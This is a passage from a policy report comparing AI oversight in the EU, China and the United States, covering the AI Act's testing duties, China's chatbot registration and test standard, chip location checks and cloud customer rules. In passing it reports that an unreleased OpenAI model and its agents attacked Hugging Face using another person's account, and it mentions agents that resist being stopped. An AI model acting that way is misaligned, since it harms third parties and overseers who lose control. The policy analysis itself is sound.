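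Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a very large scale, have further duties. They must evaluate the models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. These duties also apply to developers who release their models openly.

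No notified body certifies these models. Developers can instead show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. The Code is voluntary and, unlike a harmonised standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

The Code's chapter on safety and security commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, good information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. A signatory can do without them in two situations:

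- The model is at least as safe, with respect to the risk in question, as an earlier model whose risks the company had judged acceptable.
- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

In both cases the developer makes the initial judgment and has to justify it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. The exception for similar models saves evaluators from repeating work after a minor update, but it relies on the developer's own comparison, which outside evaluators might have challenged. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator could be used often, because there are so few. If several developers planned releases for the same month, some might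 find that no evaluator was available.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not expressly require outsiders to do it. The explicit commitment to outside testing is in the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that its own tests are enough, although it would have to persuade the AI Office.

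### A small firm builds a recruitment tool

Suppose a firm in Brno with 12 employees builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool runs on a model from a large American developer. The firm starts selling the tool in January 2028, and a public hospital in Vienna buys it through a reseller.

The American developer must give the Brno firm information about the model's abilities and limits. It must also agree in writing on the technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it for dangers such as cyberattacks. The developer does not have to check whether the tool ranks nurses fairly.

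The Brno firm is the provider of the recruitment tool, so it must supply the hospital with a system that meets the Act's requirements and instructions for using it. It carries out all six steps of the conformity assessment itself. As a small company, it can use a simplified form for the documentation. The reseller only has to check that the tool has the CE mark, declaration and instructions, unless it sells the tool under its own brand, which makes it the provider. No importer is involved because the firm is in the EU.

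The hospital has to assign a competent person to oversee the tool, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. As a public body, it must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it starts using the tool. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office has published a draft template for this assessment. If the hospital later adapts the tool to choose which employees to dismiss, it will probably become the provider of the modified system.

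Suppose the developer updates its model, and the tool begins to mark down applicants who have taken a career break, recommending 10 percent of them for interview instead of 20 percent. The hospital gets 50 such applicants a year, so it sees about five recommendations instead of ten. Chance alone would produce a result that low about one year in 20, so the hospital might not suspect a problem. If the Brno firm collects results from 40 similar customers, it will see about 200 recommendations instead of 400, which is far too large a drop to be chance.

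It therefore makes sense that the Act requires the provider to collect experience from its customers and deployers to report problems. But the firm can react sooner if it knows about the update. Article 25 does not specifically require the developer to announce updates, so the firm should ask for this in the written agreement. The update may also count as a substantial modification and trigger a new assessment if the firm did not allow for such updates in its original assessment and this one makes the tool break the Act's requirements.

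### The AI Office's powers and first requests

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that a developer builds on its own model (with some exceptions), and AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about AI models, carry out its own evaluations, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €40 billion in revenue could owe €1.2 billion, compared with the $1 million maximum for a first violation in Illinois. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, in which case the developer would have no say over who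 tests it.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises. The Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. OpenAI lets outside assessors talk to approved employees, but a company cannot legally restrict the Office's officials to employees it has approved. The officials have no right of entry outside the EU, where many of the people who know most about the leading American models work. A company that disobeys certain orders can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

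So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set of requests, it asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

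On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their testing accidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said that both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reports that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that investigations were a possible next step.

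The companies may dispute how far the Act covers these accidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could argue that a sealed test that failed still counts as testing before release. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

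### Too costly, or too little checking?

The best evidence for the complaint about cost and delay comes from the EU. Its lawmakers concluded that starting the high-risk duties without standards or working authorities could raise costs significantly. They also simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, and moved AI in machinery to separate rules to avoid overlaps. But the Omnibus gives no estimate of the cost per company, and nobody can measure the full cost of duties that have not yet started. The lawmakers' explanation suggests that much of the burden came from uncertainty about how to comply, which finished standards would reduce.

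Others think the Act already trusts companies too much. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties for frontier models rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. The Commission has learned of incidents through the press, which supports their argument.

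There is less evidence about self-assessment of high-risk systems, since providers have not had to do it yet. Fines look like a weak incentive for small companies, because they cannot exceed the lower of the two limits. If the Brno firm earns €2 million a year, the maximum fine for most breaches is €60,000. Suppose a thorough assessment costs it €40,000 more than a superficial one, and it estimates a 10 percent chance that an authority would notice the difference. The expected fine is then at most €6,000. Losing the right to sell its only product would hurt the firm far more, so the threat of withdrawal may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

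National authorities could address this problem by back-checking a random sample of self-assessed recruitment tools, rather than sending every tool to a notified body. Assessing every tool would be expensive for small firms, and there might not be enough qualified bodies. It would not necessarily solve the problem either, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed.

The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to the other seven areas in Annex III without a new law. Before doing so, it has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough staff.

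## China: standards, registration and state-linked testing

The EU lets most providers assess their own high-risk systems before sale. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must also satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the government regulator for the internet, data and AI. The CAC gets access to the service before launch and can withhold approval until the company fixes what officials object to. So far, they have objected mainly to what chatbots say. Chinese officials and their advisers have also begun to write about whether people can stop an AI agent, but this has received less attention.

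### What "safe and controllable" means

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, cites this passage in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). Later official statements use similar words. In 2025 an official at the national computer emergency centre spoke of a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

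The Chinese word for safety, *ānquán*, also means security. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard for generative AI services, uses "security" in its own English title. Its American translators mostly chose "safety", because the text deals more with accidents than with sabotage.

The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", which broadens what counts as a safety risk. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, lists foreign export restrictions on chips, software and tools as a risk to supply-chain security. English speakers would rarely call a chip shortage an AI safety problem, but the Chinese term can cover it along with poisoned training data and politically forbidden answers.

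"Controllable" also has two uses. It can mean that people keep the final decision over what an AI system does, or that a buyer does not depend on an outside supplier. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) reports that most Chinese banks run purchased models on their own premises to keep outside technology safe and controllable. A bank could have this kind of control and still be unable to stop its AI payment agent.

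Sheehan and Singer (2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*) think the Chinese Communist Party fears that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

### Who can give orders

The CAC issues binding rules, often jointly with ministries. For example, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security co-signed its 2022 rules on synthetic media, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*. Most of the other organisations can only advise, although a company may find their advice hard to ignore.

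| Body | What it does | What it can make a developer do |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public AI services and runs campaigns against misuse | Change a service before launch |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Co-writes some rules; its institutes write standards and test models | Follow the rules it has signed |
| TC260, the standards committee | Writes technical standards under the CAC's guidance | Nothing directly, but its standards support registration |
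| CAICT and similar institutes | Test models, draft standards and advise the government | Nothing on their own authority |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Collects companies' safety commitments | Nothing; signing is voluntary |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents Chinese experts abroad | Nothing |
| Developers | Assess their own services and help to write the standards | They can demand safety commitments from firms that sell them data |

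The standard for generative AI services shows how closely these groups work together. The 41 organisations that drafted it include Baidu, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard is officially only a recommendation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company. But a developer that ignored it would need another way to persuade the CAC.

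CAICT drafted looser commitments through the alliance and published them in December 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 17 companies signed at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organise their safety teams and test their models by trying to make them misbehave. By January 2026, there were 22 signatories.

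Nobody seems to check these disclosures systematically, though CAICT suggests that the industry could use tests to verify them in future. DeepSeek did not join when companies renewed and slightly expanded the commitments in July 2025. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that made similar promises at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a patchy record.

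The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes but does not test models itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls it a coalition that mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. A few months after its launch, it still had no dedicated staff or budget. An official from China's main planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it, but their exact relationship is unclear.

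Some of its members do test models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used test software from the UK AI Security Institute. The laboratory can only publish its results, but the CAC could act on them if such testing became part of registration.

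### Registering a public chatbot

Suppose a company in Chengdu trains its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot that answers health questions. Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI requires the company to complete a security assessment and register if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover typical chatbots.

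The registration system grew out of older rules for recommendation algorithms, which a company could register up to ten working days after launch. That procedure still exists and is largely a formality. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 to describe a second, much harder procedure for public generative AI. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, and the procedures were already changing.

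#### The company's own assessment

The Chengdu company can assess the chatbot itself or hire an outside tester, according to BestHub's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security*. It starts by sampling each source of training data before collecting from it, and must avoid any source where more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection. If it buys data, the seller has to provide commitments and evidence about the data's origin and safety, which the company must review. This gives the company a reason to ask its data contractor about grading rules and faulty examples, though the contractor could still give a misleading answer.

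The company also prepares at least 2,000 test questions to find out what the finished model will say. The main checks are as follows:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect the filtered training data | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Software inspects the same data | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Testers check the model's answers | A sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions | 90 percent free of all listed risks |

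The 31 listed risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other three groups cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services such as medical information.

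The company needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups but only 20 for each other risk. At these minimums, three quarters of the questions would be about values and discrimination. Danger to somebody's physical or mental health, probably the most important risk for a health chatbot, could account for as few as 20 of the 2,000 questions. The pass mark applies to all the risks combined, so a chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all 20 and good answers to the rest would score 99 percent.

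Two further sets, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. It should refuse the questions in one set and answer those in the other. The second set includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a developer cannot pass simply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

The list does not name help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the entries on terrorism and national security might cover some of it. It also does not include agents that resist being stopped. The standard has some rules relevant to control, such as regular checks for hidden backdoors and monitoring for inputs meant to hijack the model, but the 90 percent pass mark applies only to content.

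#### The regulator's own check

The company sends the provincial branch of the CAC its self-assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords, data-labelling rules and user agreement. It also creates test accounts so officials can try the chatbot. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced these tests, but did not say to whom. They disagreed about whether provincial officials run tests themselves or just forward the documents to Beijing.

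If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail the process because it can keep trying, though this may take a long time. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that the whole procedure takes three to six months.

Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's argument, at least for public chatbots in 2024.

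#### After launch

Once the chatbot is running, the company must display the model's name and registration number. Under the standard, the company should also handle complaints, employ enough people to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. It should update its blocked keywords weekly and its test questions monthly, and assess the model again after an important update. Bit Wise's sources said the CAC stays in contact with companies, much as it does when supervising social media platforms.

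Apps that use an already registered model need only a lighter registration with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A second company building an app on the Chengdu model would therefore not have to repeat the model's tests, but it may have added tools or instructions that nobody examined during the first registration.

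The register had 346 fully registered services at the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By the end of June 2026 it had 988, plus 598 apps on the lighter route, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. In July the CAC added seven services that run on users' own devices, including Apple Intelligence.

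### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

Official thinking about loss of control and open models appears mostly in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. The national computer emergency centre prepared it with research institutions and companies, under the CAC's guidance. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in China's official Science and Technology Daily, presents the framework as a response to rapid changes in AI over the previous year.

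The 2024 version of the framework gave separate advice to developers, service providers, organisations that use AI in important sectors, and the general public. The new version organises its advice by stage of an AI system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, whoever deploys a system should check outside tools for weaknesses, and the operator should keep logs once the system is running. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards expert in China, predicts that this approach will leave fewer gaps. But if a bank and its software integrator both take part in deployment, they would still have to agree which of them checks the tools.

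The framework also introduces five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on what a system is for, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Authorities for finance, health and other sectors are supposed to adapt the levels to their own fields.

The 2024 version advised companies to consider the supply-chain security of their chips, software, computing facilities and data, and to fix weaknesses quickly. A technical document from the same year required a supply-chain security assessment of a model's underlying hardware, according to CSET, an American research centre that translated it. Version 2.0 keeps supply-chain security among its governance measures and links it with open-source software.

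Anyone can download an open model, so its developer cannot recall it or restrict its use. Framework 2.0 warns that a flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain the model. It proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

CAICT illustrates the difficulty with Ollama, a program that many people use to run open models such as DeepSeek's on their own computers. Ollama left a network port open by default and did not ask for a password, so a stranger could reach the model and the data around it even if DeepSeek had made no mistake. Registering the original model would not have changed Ollama's default settings.

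To address loss of control, the drafters recommend that people keep the final say at critical stages, and suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in the new version. A technical standard would have to be more specific, for example about whether one-click control also cancels queued payments.

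Such standards could come quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Britain's work on a voluntary code has moved more slowly.

### State-linked benchmarks and rules for companions

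The South China Morning Post reported that in mid-2026 another institute under the industry ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help build an AI safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. The centre said existing frameworks did not meet the need. The benchmark will cover content, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and combine automated attacks with human judgment.

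The new benchmark will include 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, which the centre helped to write. If the risks themselves are also the same, the benchmark may make registration tests more consistent but do little to measure how controllable AI systems are.

CAICT already runs an AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 partners. The benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, including hiding instructions in a model's input. A 2025 revision added frontier risks as one of five areas. Two benchmarks from institutes under the same ministry could help check each other's results, but only if the institutes publish comparable results. CAICT complains that different institutions' tests are hard to compare because the institutions have not agreed on methods, data or measurements.

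The CAC has also extended its rules beyond political content. Around the turn of 2026 it published draft rules for AI companions, which CAICT describes as the first systematic rules for such services. The rules took effect on 15 July, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents because of them. Companies can therefore respond quickly when the CAC prioritises a risk.

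### What the regulator's power achieves

To register its chatbot, the Chengdu company writes its own test questions and may choose its own outside tester. But the CAC can then have the chatbot retested by people the company did not choose, as in the Gujarat back-checks. Switching to a more lenient tester would not get the company past this second check. The authorities can also demand changes before anybody uses the service, which the British institute cannot do.

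Repeating tests takes a lot of work, though. The register gained 642 services in the 15 months to June 2026, or about 43 a month, and some presumably needed several rounds. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough checks only for high-risk models. Companies may also neglect the stricter parts of the standard. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can fully enforce it, given fierce competition and how quickly companies release new models.

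Outsiders learn very little from the checks. The CAC publishes the names of services that pass but not of those that fail. A hospital considering the Chengdu model can see that it is registered, but not how narrowly it passed or how many attempts it took. CAICT publishes some results, reporting that language models invent facts in more than 10 percent of outputs and that models that also handle images do so in more than 30 percent. Its report does not break these figures down by model, so they would not help the hospital choose one.

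A tester close to the state does not have to depend on developers' fees, although it is unclear who pays the CAC's contractors. But it may share the government's priorities, and Sheehan and Singer think China currently gives more weight to AI development than to risk. CAICT helps write the companies' commitments, hosts their disclosures, runs tests and advises the government. These roles would make it harder for CAICT to announce that a leading national model was unsafe, or that commitments it had helped write were not working.

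CAICT says, however, that methods for identifying AI risks are seriously inadequate, and that companies building on somebody else's model often know little about its data or parameters. These companies can add filters, but filters cannot remove faults inside the model. CAICT also finds that companies rarely share information about weaknesses and incidents, and that a small safety department has trouble influencing a large corporation.

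Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, wants the state to prepare for an AI "Chernobyl". In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025) argues that existing approaches pay too little attention to who creates a risk and to its long-term effects. He proposes safety thresholds, worst-case plans and backup systems.

In 2024, TC260 suggested that China register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability, with safeguards from the design stage onwards. This was only advice, and it did not specify the level. Such a threshold would cover more than the present register, which depends on whether a service reaches the public. Under the present rules, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it only inside the company without registering it. OpenAI's unreleased model attacked Hugging Face in such a setting.

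## Chips, cloud and software: what suppliers can check

A Chinese developer can avoid registering a model by using it only inside the company, but it cannot train a large model without advanced chips. It has to buy the chips or rent them from a cloud provider, and few companies sell chips or cloud computing on the necessary scale. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares advanced AI to mining and heavy industry because the equipment is expensive and larger producers get more out of each pound they spend, which leaves room for only a few. A check by one supplier can therefore reach many developers, including those that would never invite an outside evaluator.

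A chip maker can refuse a sale, and a cloud provider can limit or close an account. The cloud provider also has records of who paid and how many chips they used. But neither supplier knows much about what the customer is doing. Customers who rent servers choose their own software and can encrypt their data, and some newer chips can process that data in a protected area that the cloud provider cannot read. The provider may see 5,000 processors working for a month without knowing whether the customer is designing medicines or training a model to break into banks.

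It is harder to hide the size of a job. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40 percent of that during training. To reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, within 60 days, a customer would need about 48,000 of them. The provider would notice this from the bill, but running a popular chatbot could keep just as many chips busy, so the provider would have to ask the customer whether the chips were being used to train a model or to run one.

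### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that a shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

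One way to catch this relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a buyer has promised to keep a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and the checker has a trusted "landmark" server in Singapore:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip has answered.
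3. The server stops the clock and calculates how far away the chip could be.

If t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of the signal, the greatest possible distance is

d = c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 km away, or 600 km if the signal travelled only through fibre. Shenzhen, China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

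| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply | Fastest reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 2,200 km | 15 milliseconds | 22 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 milliseconds | 26 milliseconds |

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested network. But a smuggler can only delay a reply, not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Malaysia. Locations near a border are harder to verify. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a server in Hanoi would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China, and the chip may take longer than that to sign the number. More servers in other directions would narrow down the area.

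The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If somebody extracted it, a cheap computer in Malaysia could respond while the chip worked in China. A smuggled chip might also never respond. The checker would notice, but broken and stored chips don't respond either, so somebody would have to visit the site. Transformer describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, as extremely short of resources.

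### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chip makers to track advanced chips abroad. A draft from the US House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed them to use signal checks, on-site audits, or regular certificates from American companies that control the chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that signal checks are the hardest to evade. In September 2026 CSET, the American research centre, concluded that they were also the cheapest.

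In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The company already sold software that could do some of what was required. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, helps customers monitor how well their chips are working, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could also show which country the chips were in.

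On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the Commerce Department will be able to audit which chips a provider has and where they are. Nvidia will also check sites after delivery. Three days later, senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had ended up in China.

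The bill was close to becoming law by then. A House committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version she describes requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so chip makers might be able to comply without signal checks. They would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

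#### What Nvidia loses and gains

Nvidia pays for the software, servers and staff that tracking requires, and it could lose sales if foreign buyers prefer chips that do not report their location to an American company. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that tracking would help American companies export more. Without it, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous export licences, which smugglers exploit. This argument has become stronger since November, when BIS began to require licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries because of the risk of diversion, since a seller that could show where its chips were would have a better case for a licence.

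Privacy and security are more serious objections. A data centre's owner may not want a foreign company to know where its chips are, and any new software that communicates with the outside world gives attackers another target. The campaigners answer that the signal method protects privacy because it needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply. Grunewald says modern AI chips can already prove their identity. This is a good answer for a bank worried about its customers' data, but it would be less satisfactory to a foreign defence ministry that wants to keep a data centre's location secret.

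The bill would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster wants to go further next year by proposing that advanced chips be required to verify their licence before connecting. An authority could then disable a stolen chip, and perhaps stop a dangerous model running on it. But a fault in the licence system, or a thief with the right key, might also disable a hospital's computers. The present bill carries much less of this risk because it only deals with a chip's location.

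### The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Kuala Lumpur does not need to smuggle one to Shenzhen. The rented chip would pass every location check, so somebody has to find out who the customer is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to access the account. Providers would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have the same duties.

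The provider would also have to report any foreign customer that used its computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS did not define "large" in the proposal but planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them. It suggested that they might include the amount of computing used in training. The provider would have to identify the customer and report that the training run existed, but BIS had not yet decided whether to ask for more, such as the model's purpose or its safety tests.

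Providers often cannot see what their customers are doing, so the definition of knowledge was important. BIS included awareness of a high probability, and would infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A provider that rented out 48,000 chips for two months without asking why would have had a weak claim that it did not know, even if the customer had encrypted everything. Deliberate violations could have led to criminal penalties.

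#### Would it have worked?

BIS estimated that the plan would cost the industry between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because BIS counted 25 providers for the lower figure and added 1,812 telecommunications resellers for the upper one, though it did not expect the rule to affect most of those resellers. It assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year and spend about $39 checking each one. The largest clouds probably open far more accounts, but $39 is a small expense when the customer will spend thousands of dollars.

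Providers were more worried about losing customers. When BIS first asked for comments, some companies warned that foreign customers might move to foreign clouds if the government could restrict their accounts. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effect on businesses and on users who value privacy. BIS responded to some of the earlier complaints by letting providers design their own procedures and dropping the idea of collecting national identification numbers. It also offered exemptions to providers with good anti-abuse programmes, and noted that many already collected most of the information.

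The strongest objection to identity checks was that criminals would lie. Some commenters told BIS that hackers knew how to get round the checks, and the think tank ITIF said in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposals would be ineffective. This is persuasive for small accounts, since a hacker needs only a few servers and a stolen identity. OpenAI's agents used somebody else's account during the Hugging Face attack, and a check on its owner would have found nothing wrong. The objection is less persuasive for training a frontier model. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, 48,000 chips would cost about $138 million for 60 days, and few people can spend that much under a false name. The customer could still divide the work among several cloud providers, none of which would see the whole job.

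BIS never made the proposal final, and the AGORA database of AI laws lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. That May, BIS published milder guidance, which Mondaq summarises in *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In it, BIS warned suppliers to be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, because the models might have military or intelligence uses.

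### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026 BIS returned to cloud computing with a rule that took effect immediately, though the agency is still accepting comments. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to sell chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another restricted country. The limit is roughly the power of 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

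The supplier has to ask whether the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and keep records of the answer. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping anything. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. A data centre that already serves restricted customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can affect chips that arrived years ago.

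The limit is low compared with the needs of frontier developers. At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer that wanted to reach that total in 60 days without exceeding the limit anywhere would need chips in at least 64 data centres. Those data centres would have to share the work to train a single model, and BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres that share work, so the developer would still exceed the limit. It could still train smaller models separately, or use a front company whose owners the data centre failed to trace.

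The rule controls which countries' companies get computing power, while the reporting duty proposed in 2024 would have informed the government about potentially dangerous models from any foreign customer. The new customer check would not stop a French company from renting 48,000 chips to train a model for cyberattacks, but the data centre or its chip supplier would need a licence if a Chinese company rented 800 chips for harmless medical research. Neither measure would have shown whether anyone could stop a model after training.

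Chip suppliers and data centres have to pay for the checks and may lose Chinese customers. Nvidia said in July that proposed restrictions could have "a material impact on our business", The Standard reports. But data centres have a strong reason to comply, because any that ignore the rule may not get more American chips.

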